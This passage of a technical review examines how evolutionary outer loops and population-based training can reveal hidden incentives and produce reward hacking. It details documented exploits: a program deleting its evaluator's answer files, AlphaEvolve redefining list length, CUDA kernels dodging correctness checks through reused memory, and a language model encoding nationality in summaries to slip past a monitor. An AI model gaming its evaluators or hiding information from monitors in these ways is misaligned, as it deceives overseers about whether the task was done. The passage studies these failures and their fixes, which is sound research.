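*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) reports some of the most striking strategies of this kind, which emerged without an evolutionary outer loop. The agents were trained to play hide-and-seek with large-scale standard reinforcement learning. Their environment contained movable boxes and ramps, but their objective was only to hide or to find the hiders.

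The agents went through six phases of strategy. For example, when hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers' usual approach stopped working, and the seekers learned to get over obstacles with ramps. Each new strategy changed the problem facing the other team. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum, a series of increasingly difficult tasks that arises from the competition itself.

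The mechanism needs only gradient updates, without an outer loop to copy successful agents or change their hyperparameters. If a seeker happens to get over a wall and find a hider, reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to this more likely. As more seekers do this, hiders that prevent it earn more reward, and their networks change in turn.

Competition between learning agents can produce tool use, teamwork and a sequence of surprising strategies, so these are not evidence of evolution on their own. Anyone who credits the outer loop with a strategy in a competitive game has to show that the loop contributed more than competition alone would have.

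The outer loop may still have mattered in Capture the Flag, despite the hide-and-seek result. Agents trained by self-play in Capture the Flag learned nothing from match results alone, and those rewarded with the game's standard points levelled off below strong human players. An outer loop may help in such a game by finding rewards that agents can learn from by gradient descent. It would then make a strategy easier to reach, while reinforcement learning would still produce the behaviour.

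Doulazmi and colleagues list a 2025 paper by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, on driving agents trained through self-play, among recent uses of population-based training (PBT). If such agents drive in an unexpected way, the use of PBT somewhere in their training is weak evidence that selection was the cause, because self-play alone may have produced the behavior.

### Language models as teachers and students

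*PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) compares a population of language models with a baseline in which a single model writes small programming problems and then solves them, while a program checks the answers by running the code. In the population, four teachers write problems and four students solve them. All eight share one model with seven billion weights, and each trains its own LoRA weights.

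A student earns a reward for correct answers. For a valid problem, the teacher's reward is

R = 1 − (share of the student's attempts that succeed), or 0 if none succeed

If the student solves a problem once in eight attempts, the teacher earns 0.875. The teacher earns nothing for an impossible problem or one that the student solves every time, so its best choice is a problem that the student can only just solve. Every ten training steps, the outer loop replaces the lowest-rated teacher and student with mutated copies or mixtures of better ones.

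The single model's problems became simpler over time. By step 100, one of its programs only multiplied a number by 3. The teachers' programs became more complex, and the students' success rate rose and fell as each side caught up with the other. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the population averaged 27.0% and the single model 17.3%. Across seven mathematics tests, the population averaged 38.2% and the single model 34.1%, although neither had trained on mathematics problems.

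The most informative comparison used just one teacher and one student. This left no alternatives to select from, yet the pair still avoided the slide into easy problems and beat the single model on most tests. Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the two roles was the main cause of the improvement. They also say that new behaviour comes from gradient updates, while the evolutionary step only recombines and alters what the models have already learned.

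Larger populations showed bigger swings between teachers and students, but either selection or more varied partners could have caused this. Each member trained as much as the single model did, so a population of eight received eight times as much training. The main experiments did not include a population of eight with replacement switched off.

It is also debatable which behaviour was unexpected. The teachers' reward directly favours hard problems, so rising difficulty is roughly what the designers asked for. The single model's drift towards trivial problems is more surprising, and it happened without any selection. One set of weights earned the rewards for both roles, and easy problems made the solving reward easier to earn.

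### Comparing training with and without selection

An experiment that isolates the outer loop would keep the environment, the amount of training and the opponents the same, and change only whether selection takes place. Xu and colleagues came close to this when they compared PBT with independent runs, but their language models never played each other, so they did not have to control for opponents.

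In Capture the Flag, the simplest version would train two groups of thirty agents from the same starting weights and settings, with the same matchmaking and number of games. In one group, weak agents would copy strong ones and mutate, while in the other, every agent would keep its own lineage and original settings. Researchers would then count how often camping or base defence appeared in each group.

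However, selection also changes the opponents, because when it improves some agents, everyone in that group faces stronger players. To keep the opponents equal, researchers could save players at regular intervals from a separate run and train both groups against them. But saved players cannot respond to new strategies, so a hide-and-seek arms race would stop. Researchers could therefore run the comparison both ways, with live opponents and with saved ones. If selection made base defence more common in live play but not against saved players, it probably acted by changing the opponents.

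A third group could train without copying networks, using the schedule of internal rewards from a winning lineage. If those agents also learned to defend, the evolved rewards would be enough to explain the behaviour.

Each condition would need several populations, because agents that have copied each other are not independent. Suppose researchers train three populations with selection and three without, and a tactic appears in all of the first three and none of the others. If selection made no difference, a split that extreme in either direction would still occur one time in ten. With ten populations per condition, finding the tactic in eight populations with selection and two without would be stronger evidence, since a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

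## Incentives that selection follows and gradient descent ignores

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested on a small scale whether learners would sacrifice performance now to make later data easier. They trained very simple learners by gradient descent alone, then trained the same learners with population-based training (PBT) as an outer loop, leaving the loss or reward unchanged. The behaviour almost never appeared with gradient descent alone, but it often appeared when PBT was added.

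### Changing the users instead of the predictions

Suppose a news site judges its recommender by how often it correctly predicts what users will click. Half the users are sports fans, whose clicks it predicts correctly 90% of the time. The other half have broad tastes, and it is right about them 10% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 50%. If its recommendations drive away people with broad tastes until they make up a tenth of the users, accuracy rises to 82%, although the predictions haven't improved for anyone.

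Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, a change in an algorithm's data caused by its own outputs. The recommender could change who uses the site, as here, or what the remaining users like. Such shifts can also be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicts. The news site's designers, however, wanted better predictions for the users they had, and an accuracy score rises whether the recommender predicts those users better or makes its audience easier to predict.

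An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

On the news site, there is an incentive to drive users away whenever some users are harder to predict than others. It may be hidden from a recommender that trains only on the current click, since the loss on that click doesn't depend on who visits next week. An outer loop that compares recommenders after their users have changed may reveal it. Even then, the recommender might not pursue it, for example because it is too hard to learn which articles drive people away. Failing to observe a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the incentive is hidden, which is why Krueger and colleagues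 designed two tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its current choice and on its own previous one:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

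Defecting now earns the agent 1/2 more than cooperating, whatever it did last time. But the reward is 1 higher if the agent cooperated last time, so an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −1/2.

In this game, cooperation stands for any behaviour that gives up some performance now to improve the agent's future situation. The researchers wanted the agent to defect, so they set the discount factor to 0. Training then counted only the immediate reward, which should lead the agent to defect.

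The agent consists of a single adjustable number that sets its probability of defecting. Training uses REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed. If the agent cooperates with probability p at every step, its average reward is

p − p/2 − 1/2

The first term is the benefit of having cooperated last time, and the second is the cost of cooperating now. The last choice is already made, so the gradient includes only the cost, and training lowers p. Comparing two agents includes both terms, which add up with the constant to (p − 1)/2. An agent with p = 0.9 averages −0.05 and one with p = 0.1 averages −0.45, so selection favours the more cooperative agent.

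### Population size and the interval between comparisons

Krueger and colleagues trained populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. Population-based training (PBT) tuned the learning rate and replaced the worst fifth of the population with copies from the best fifth. Fitness was the reward on the last step before each comparison. Agents in large populations often ended up cooperating, especially when PBT compared them at short intervals.

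A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, which selection can then spread. The agents' starting numbers came from a standard normal distribution, so about 1.4% of agents began by cooperating at least 90% of the time. A population of 10 has a 13% chance of containing at least one such agent, and a population of 100 has a 76% chance. A population of 1,000 contains about 14 on average.

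A short interval between comparisons gives the outer loop more opportunities to act and gradient training less time to undo the copied behaviour. With a learning rate of 0.1, REINFORCE takes roughly 270 steps on average to bring an agent down from 90% cooperation to 50%. With a learning rate of 1, the highest starting value in the experiments, it takes only about 27. If comparisons are much further apart than that, most of the copied cooperation disappears before selection can favour it again.

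### Cooperation at an interval of one step

Cooperation appeared even when PBT's outer loop compared agents after every step, so optimising over a longer period than the inner loop cannot be the only reason PBT reveals the incentive.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate and earn 0. One of them, A, switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another agent, B. On the next step, B defects for the first time and earns 1/2, but A has now defected twice in a row and earns −1/2. The outer loop copies B over A, which changes nothing because both defect. On the third step both earn −1/2, less than the cooperators, and the outer loop starts replacing them with cooperators. After the fifth comparison no defectors are left.

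The same rule can also protect defection. In a population of steady defectors, the first agent to cooperate earns −1 on that step, and the outer loop immediately overwrites that agent. So in this simplified version, an interval of one step tends to preserve whichever behaviour is already common. The real agents choose at random and start with different probabilities, which gives cooperation more chances to spread.

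Selection relies on a correlation here. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its reward tends to be higher. The researchers ran two control experiments to separate this effect from that of the longer time horizon.

One experiment replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE learner as the outer loop, which maximised total reward over the last T steps. Compared with steady defection, steady cooperation loses T/2 in reward but gains 1 on every step after the first. The net gain is T/2 − 1, which is −1/2 when T is 1 and 4 when T is 10. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. So a longer horizon alone can reveal the incentive, even without an evolutionary outer loop.

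The second control used Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. The discount factor was again 0, and the agent acted at random 10% of the time. If the agent's previous choice were unrelated to its current one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But an agent that usually cooperates has usually cooperated on the previous step too, so its estimate for cooperating stays near 0. If it starts defecting, it soon gets repeated rewards of −1/2, which lower its estimate for defecting until it switches back to cooperating.

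In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time, with both estimates near −0.07. Longer runs of 50,000 steps produced the same behaviour. However, the researchers had given the agent an artificial memory of one bad defection and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that correlation alone can reveal the incentive, but it gives little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary training.

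### A prediction that removes future noise

In the supervised-learning test, a learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, without any inputs. Both are random with a mean of 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1, while that of y₁ depends on a hidden state s. When s is 1, y₁ has variance σ², and when s is 0, y₁ is exactly 0.

The loss is the squared error, so the best predictions for the current step are 0 and 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the state on the next step will be 0, which makes y₁ perfectly predictable.

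Predicting 0 for y₂ gives an average squared error of 1, and predicting just over 0.5 gives about 1.25. A learner that always predicts 0 for both has a total error of 1 + σ² per step. One that keeps its second prediction just above 0.5 has a total error of about 1.25, which is lower when σ² exceeds 0.25. Gradient descent still pulls the second prediction towards 0, because the current loss doesn't include that prediction's effect on the next y₁.

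As in the first test, ordinary gradient training passed, while PBT with large populations often pushed the second prediction upwards. This test is slightly harder for selection than the prisoner's dilemma, where even a small increase in cooperation improves the average reward. Here, a second prediction of 0.3 raises the error without any later benefit, so some learner first has to get past 0.5 by chance. A high learning rate makes this more likely because each random value of y₂ then moves the prediction a long way.

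### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user arrives, a small neural network predicts which article that user will click, and the site puts an article in the top position. Showing an article increases that user type's interest in its topic. It also changes that type's loyalty to the site in proportion to how much those users like the article, and more loyal types visit more often.

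Shift therefore happens on this site with or without PBT. The researchers tested whether PBT would increase it in 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders. The recommenders started with identical users, but each had its own copy of the site, so their users gradually diverged. Every ten steps, PBT copied the weights of the more accurate recommenders over those of the less accurate ones. It did not tune any hyperparameters.

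Recommenders trained with PBT became accurate faster and reached higher accuracy. The mix of users and the users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, most visits typically came from a single type of user.

These results alone don't show that selection was rewarding shift. A recommender that learns quickly will show people more articles they like, which makes them more loyal and changes the mix of users. The researchers therefore compared shift at equal levels of accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, PBT caused less shift than ordinary training, and above 60% it caused more. They conclude that only fairly strong recommenders could take advantage of the revealed incentive.

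That comparison is helpful but isn't conclusive, because shift itself raises accuracy. Two recommenders could both reach 70% accuracy, one through better predictions and the other because its users had become easier to predict. A population selected for accuracy on a fixed set of simulated users would be a better control. It would still benefit from copying good weights, but changing its own users would not raise its fitness.

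The outcome also depended on the simulation's assumptions. In the main experiment, loyalty changed ten times as fast as interests. Krueger and colleagues got similar results with other rates as long as loyalty changed faster than interests and the user types started out about equally common.

### Moving learners between environments

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues tried a method called context swapping. Several learners train in separate copies of the environment and move to a different copy after every step. If there are more learners than steps between comparisons, the outer loop compares the learners before any of them returns to an environment it has influenced.

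With context swapping, an agent's reward in the prisoner's dilemma depends on what the previous occupant of its environment did. Cooperating still lowers the agent's own reward by 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next agent, which competes with it for survival. Cooperation therefore lowers an agent's relative fitness, so PBT selects against cooperating. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its original level in both tests, and no Q-learning agent came to cooperate most of the time.

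An exception was PBT with ten agents and an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. This may be because the agents rotated in a fixed order, so each always took over from the same neighbour. If that neighbour was its copy, cooperative agents would still benefit from each other.

On the simulated news site, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift under PBT, and it slowed learning without PBT. The researchers consider the method unsuitable there because the environments grow more different over time. The best recommendations for one group of users can be wrong for another, so a recommender that keeps moving between groups has to learn several tasks at once.

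Swapping may also have failed because some of the extra shift was a side effect of faster learning. With 20 recommenders and comparisons every ten steps, swapping should have greatly weakened the link between a recommender's influence on users and its own fitness. If selection for that influence had caused the extra shift, swapping should have reduced the shift, but it did not. This makes the news-site experiment weaker evidence than the two simpler tests.

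Another approach is to measure the shift directly. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a method that learns how users' preferences change, predicts the effect of a new recommender before deployment, and penalises changes outside a range that people have defined as safe. Recommenders trained with the penalty kept preferences much closer to that range. These users were also simulated, and the paper doesn't guarantee that the results would hold for real ones. Unlike hiding the incentive, a penalty gives the recommender an incentive to keep preferences near the chosen range. A recommender with no incentive either way would let people change their minds naturally, for example after reading a good argument.

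### Four conditions for the effect

The unit tests suggest more generally that an outer loop can spread a behaviour that no gradient favours. This can happen if gradient training ignores some effect of a learner's behaviour, that effect raises the learner's later fitness, learners differ in how strongly they produce it, and the outer loop copies those with higher fitness. Any of these four conditions can fail.

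Whether the first condition holds depends on the details of training, as the Q-learning experiment showed. Language models that learn to predict human-written text appear to meet it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that this training does not reward a model for the consequences of its predictions, because the training text does not depend on what the model does. The argument does not hold when models train on AI-generated text. In multi-step reinforcement learning, gradient training usually rewards delayed effects already, so no outer loop is needed to reveal the incentive.

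The second condition is that the effect must reach the same learner's fitness score. Context swapping is meant to prevent this, and a fixed test set also prevents it. When Xu and colleagues applied PBT to language models, they calculated fitness on held-out validation problems. Answering one problem doesn't make the others easier, so there is no incentive for a model to influence later data through its answers. That incentive would exist if a company chose between versions of a chatbot based on how each version's users behaved.

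The third condition requires differences between learners to last until the next comparison. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single random number was enough to produce such differences. Influencing real users could require many coordinated choices, and copies of one pretrained language model start out with nearly the same behaviour. Useful differences might therefore be rare at first, although training could add more.

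The fourth condition is easier to meet if the gain in fitness is large compared with the noise. Xu and colleagues' method copies weights only when a learner trails the best one by more than a set threshold, so a smaller advantage would not trigger copying by itself. Their populations also had only eight members, and Krueger and colleagues found the strongest effects in much larger populations.

### Selecting settings without copying weights

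The unit tests copied weights and tuned hyperparameters, while the news-site experiment only copied weights. Krueger and colleagues point out that copying weights gives PBT more control over the result than methods such as Bayesian optimisation, which only choose hyperparameters. They did not test selection on hyperparameters alone, but we can work out what it might do in the prisoner's dilemma.

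Suppose the outer loop chooses only the learning rate, and every agent starts from a new random number. Agents with a high learning rate soon learn to defect and average −1/2. Agents with a learning rate near zero keep their initial behaviour, which is to cooperate half the time on average, so they average −1/4. Selection would therefore favour a learning rate near zero, which would preserve the agents' initial level of cooperation but would not lead to steady cooperation.

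The result changes if the outer loop can also adjust the discount factor. Cooperation lowers the reward by 1/2 now and adds 1 on the next step, which is multiplied by the discount factor during training. If the discount factor is above 1/2, cooperation increases the return that the inner loop maximizes, and gradient descent can learn it without copied weights. An outer loop may well raise the discount factor. In the simulated football experiments by Liu and colleagues, selection raised the discount factors for goals, which led the agents to plan further ahead.

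Selection can also change the reward itself, as it does in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*. In both cases, the outer loop changes what the inner loop optimises. Searches over settings that affect the reward or time horizon therefore need more caution than searches over settings like batch size.

According to *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, if the weights settle long before selection changes the population, the process can be described by an equation for the hyperparameters alone, driven by the average fitness under each setting. Copied weights then have no lasting influence, because training erases their effects before the next comparison. A hidden incentive can spread only through settings that make training more likely to produce the behaviour. This is consistent with the unit tests, where PBT had a weaker effect at long intervals.

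### Larger models

Nobody seems to have repeated the PBT experiments with a large model. The closest evidence from language models concerns the time horizon of reinforcement learning. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash to review invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the data, cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality indicated it every time.

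Ordinary reinforcement learning used the reward for the final decision to train both steps. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. It rarely triggered the monitor that checked for mentions of nationality, yet it scored higher than should have been possible without that information. When the researchers trained each step only on its own reward, the model's decisions no longer depended on nationality. A short horizon in the inner loop can therefore hide an incentive in a language model too, at least in this small two-step task.

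The incentive came back when the researchers based the first step's reward on the outcome of the later loan decision. They passed each summary to a frozen model that made the decision, and rewarded the summary according to the result. Training still covered only one step at a time, but the model again learned to encode nationality in its summaries.

An outer loop could similarly bring the later outcome back into training. Farquhar and colleagues chose hyperparameters that let both methods work, without tuning them to maximise anything in particular. Suppose someone instead ran PBT on the loan models, training each step on its own reward but using the accuracy of the final decisions as fitness. Gradient training would ignore the summary's effect on the decision, but models whose summaries happened to reveal nationality would score higher and spread. Running this experiment with and without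 weight copying, and with different population sizes, would show whether selection can reveal a hidden incentive in a language model as it did in the simple tests.

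## Search that raises the score without doing the task

A search can return a high-scoring candidate that is bad at the task, for three common reasons. Suppose a program evolves walking robots in a simulator and scores each one by how far it travels in ten seconds. The score may poorly reflect the aim, so that a tall robot does well by falling over. The simulator may have a bug that throws robots forward when their feet sink into the floor. Or the ground may vary at random, and the winner may have started on a downhill slope by chance.

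Falling over and exploiting the bug are both reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way that defeats its purpose. The downhill robot was only lucky, so its score will probably drop if the program runs every robot again on new ground. The other two will score just as well as before.

### Evolved bodies, controllers and programs

The falling robot has a real precedent in simulated creatures made of blocks, which Karl Sims evolved in 1994. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes his account in its collection of first-hand reports of surprises in evolutionary experiments. Sims scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the search produced tall, rigid creatures that toppled over, some somersaulting to get further. Falling turns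 height into speed without coordinated movement, so it was much easier to evolve than walking. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

In a later experiment by Cheney and colleagues, the problem was in the simulator, which saved computation by taking longer time steps when a robot had fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, and their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing those cells upwards, which gave the robots energy they had not produced themselves and made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers then increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

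A team at the University of Freiburg used evolution strategies to train an agent on the Atari game Q\*bert. The agent learned a sequence of moves that completed the first level without starting the second. The platforms blinked, and the agent collected points for as long as the game ran. The best score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million, but this exploit makes the score useless as a measure of how well the agent plays. Evolution strategies had avoided nonsense answers in the small language-model test by Qiu and colleagues, but that result doesn't extend to every kind of exploit.

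A search over programs can damage its own evaluator. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave every candidate a perfect score.

These stories show how exploits arise but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 and published 32. They did not ask for reports of experiments in which nothing odd happened. The stories include no matched runs with gradient descent, which can also exploit a badly chosen reward.

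### AlphaEvolve and its evaluators

In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, a language model proposes changes to a program, so an exploit can use anything the model has learned about programming. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Reward hacking was a frequent problem. One mathematician said AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its length.

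A program can do this in Python. Suppose an evaluator rewards long lists of points and calls `len()` to get each list's length. A program can define a special list that contains ten points but returns a length of a thousand. Unless the evaluator counts the points itself, it will use the false length to compute the score.

The interface included a second language-model agent that checked each experiment for known loopholes before it started. It caught many common ones, but new exploits still appeared during the search. Participants often ran a short trial, found out what had gone wrong and changed the evaluator before starting a run of several days. The evidence, mainly from interviews and message logs, supports the claim that reward hacking is common in this kind of work, but Bäuerle and colleagues, who also built the interface, don't say what share of the experiments had problems.

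Georgiev and colleagues encountered the same problem in their mathematical experiments. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, an evaluator might test whether a function is positive at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) would pass because it equals 1 at all of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

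A search can also take a shortcut by using information that was unintentionally included in its input. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for a function that assigns a number to each stage of a geometric procedure. The number should fall as the procedure advances, which helps to prove that the procedure eventually ends. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve used signals that tracked how far the procedure had got, such as the number of certain objects created so far. A countdown based on such a signal falls at every step but gives no insight into the geometry.

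Sometimes the evaluator's formula is wrong, and an ordinary search solves a slightly different problem from the stated one. In one AlphaEvolve problem, the goal was to find a function that minimizes a certain ratio. The numerator should be the largest absolute value in a list of numbers, but Wang and colleagues point out that the evaluator took the absolute value of the largest number. For the numbers 2 and −5, the correct result is 5, but the evaluator would return 2. AlphaEvolve reported a ratio of 1.4557, a slight improvement on the earlier 1.4581, but the functions behind both results score substantially worse under the correct formula.

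### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combines language models with evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Sakana claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

Outside tests could not confirm the speed-ups. In a correction quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana AI said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. According to Import AI (2025), the problem came to light when a Twitter user examined some of the kernels.

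Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an updated test of kernel-writing, describes one way a memory exploit can work. The kernel does nothing, but the evaluator reads its result from reused memory. If a correct answer from an earlier calculation is still there, the kernel passes. It also scores very well on speed because it finishes almost immediately.

### An architecture search for Gemini

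Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read the internal activity of a larger language model. The search generated about 2,500 probe architectures, trained each one by gradient descent, and used its weighted error on validation data as its fitness.

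The search started from a probe that scores every word fragment in a prompt and takes a weighted average. In a very long prompt, thousands of harmless fragments can dilute a short harmful passage. Early in the run, AlphaEvolve replaced the average with a maximum, which the researchers had also found. The final architecture was much more complicated, using both maximum and minimum scores, adding gates that scale the signals, and penalising the weights in two ways during training.

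The table compares the starting probe with two evolved ones. The first three rows give the percentage of attacks each probe missed. Only attacks in long prompts counted towards fitness. Jailbreaks are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

| Measure | Starting probe | Early evolved probe | Final evolved probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in long prompts | 87.9 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4 | 42.3 | 11.3 |
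| Attacks rewritten as stories | 43.4 | 28.1 | 27.6 |
| Weighted test error, all measures | 3.53 | 2.87 | 2.53 |

The evolved probes did far better on the long prompts that the search selected for. They improved on one of the two kinds of attack left out of the fitness score and got worse on the other. These results are for individual trained probes and have fairly wide error margins, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The best probe people designed without AlphaEvolve was about as good as the final evolved one.

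Test results improved less than expected from the fitness curve. Kramár and colleagues think much of the large early improvement in fitness came from lucky random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights.

Late in the run, the programs contained strange comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Selection probably had little to do with these comments, since one of the prompts had told the language model to suggest a crazy idea that nobody else would think of.

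The clearest reward hacking occurred in a separate AlphaEvolve project, which searched for better ways to write jailbreaks. Some of the jailbreaks were so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The evaluator counted a missing reply as a successful attack, so crashing a server earned a high score. The researchers fixed this by counting a missing reply as a failure.

### The best of many equal candidates

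A search can produce an impressive winner even when all the candidates are equally good. Suppose every candidate has a true accuracy of 80%, and the outer loop tests each one on 250 questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a score, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 250) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 percentage points. A single candidate is as likely to score too high as too low. But the outer loop picks the highest score, and with more candidates there is a better chance that at least one has been very lucky.

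If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of 10 candidates scores on average about 1.54 standard errors (3.9 points) above its true accuracy, so it appears to be 83.9% accurate. The best of 100 scores about 2.51 standard errors (6.3 points) too high and appears to be 86.3% accurate, though the true accuracy is 80% in both cases.

The outer loop usually gives every candidate the same questions, which makes the effect smaller. Some questions are easy for every candidate and some are too hard for any, so only the rest can separate them. Suppose every candidate gets 190 questions right and 40 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 20. The average is still 80%, but each score now has a standard error of only 0.9 points. The best of 10 candidates then scores about 1.4 points too high, and the best of 100 about 2.2.

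Scoring every candidate on the same 250 questions can still overstate the winner's accuracy. If the questions happen to be easier than usual, they raise all the scores by a similar amount, so the ranking may be right even though the scores are too high.

Evolutionary search can also select a candidate because it happens to suit the particular test questions. Its descendants may inherit the lucky answers and add more, so the whole population's test scores can rise without any improvement at the task.

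Kramár and colleagues' results show how much it matters which data they used to pick a seed. They trained the early evolved probe with 100 random seeds, and the median seed had a test error of 3.7%. They reported 2.9%, the test error of the seed that did best on the validation data. Another seed had a test error of 2.0%, but choosing it for that reason would have made the test data part of the search.

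### Fresh tests and repeated evaluation

The most direct way to correct for a lucky winner is to score it on a new test that played no part in the search. In the example with independent errors, the best of 100 candidates would average 80% on 250 new questions instead of 86.3%. This works only if nobody uses the new test to choose between candidates. If a researcher tries ten finalists on it and reports the best score, that score is biased upward in the same way.

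Repeated evaluation makes a candidate less likely to win by luck during the search. Averaging four independent evaluations halves the standard error but takes four times as much computation. Repeating the test on the same questions with new training seeds reduces only the luck that comes from training, so a candidate that happens to suit those questions will keep its advantage. Kramár and colleagues included several seeds in each evaluation and also tried simulating the search to see whether reducing the noise further would be worth the computation.

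The same check is useful for agents that edit training code, such as Karpathy's Autoresearch. An agent could change the random seed, get a slightly better score and keep the change. Rerunning the old and new code with several fresh seeds would show whether an accepted change had helped.

Rerunning the evaluation or changing the problems doesn't reliably catch reward hacking. A kernel that reads an old answer from memory can pass every run, and new problems won't help if the evaluator still reads from the same memory.

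### Reviewing the evaluator and the aim

Some exploits are possible only because the program and the evaluator share code or memory. Wang and colleagues therefore have each program write its solution to a file, which a separate evaluator reads. The program cannot edit the evaluator's code. This would stop a program from rewriting its own test, but it would not correct a wrong formula such as the one with the misplaced absolute value.

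A proof can provide a stronger check for mathematical results. Georgiev and colleagues used another AI system, AlphaProof, to turn the argument for one AlphaEvolve construction into a formal proof that a computer could verify. Related constructions in higher dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked those proofs by hand. Most engineering tasks, including training a neural network, have no comparable proof of success.

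If the score poorly reflects the aim, even a flawless evaluator will reward the wrong thing. Someone has to look at what the candidates do and measure qualities that the search is not optimising. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small run, comparing fitness with these other measures, and finding out why they differ before running a larger search. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* makes a similar comparison across thousands of attempts by language-model agents, using realistic tasks that the researchers keep separate from the agents' feedback. Such checks can still miss qualities that nobody thought to measure.

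A check can also fail because its conditions differ from normal ones. In another case from Lehman and colleagues' collection, Charles Ofria wanted to prevent self-copying digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. The rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them.

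Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms now performed the speed-boosting tasks only part of the time. One that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test and copying itself faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage during the experiment itself and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

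## How predictable the resulting systems are

Even with a sound evaluator, the people running an evolutionary search may not know what kind of model they will get. They might want to predict whether a repeat of the search would reach a similar score, whether the final model will behave as expected outside its tests, and whether they can use small runs to forecast large ones. A search can be predictable in one of these ways but not another. For example, ten repeats of a search might produce ten driving programs that all score 90% in a simulator without snow but each handle real snow differently.

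### Equal fitness, different behaviour

Evolution arguably makes models less predictable because selection depends only on fitness. If two driving programs score equally in the simulator, but one would brake on snow and the other would swerve, selection favors neither. Which one spreads then depends on chance, through the starting weights, noise in the scores or the order in which candidates finish. A full description of the search, including its data and fitness function, is therefore not enough to predict how the final model will behave.

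The history of mutations also makes the resulting system harder to predict. Suppose PBT tunes three settings, and every mutation multiplies each of them by 0.8 or 1.2. One mutation has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes, so ten in a row can produce 8¹⁰ schedules, or about a billion.

That number overstates the variety. The order of the multiplications doesn't affect the final values, so each setting can end at only 11 values, and the three together at 1,331 combinations. Many schedules will also train nearly the same model. Real searches try very few of the possibilities. Xu and colleagues counted about 205 distinct configurations in their eight-learner run on logic puzzles. Still, nobody could predict the winning schedule from the description of the search.

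### The same gap in ordinary training

This argument also applies to gradient descent, which can reach many different models with the same score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

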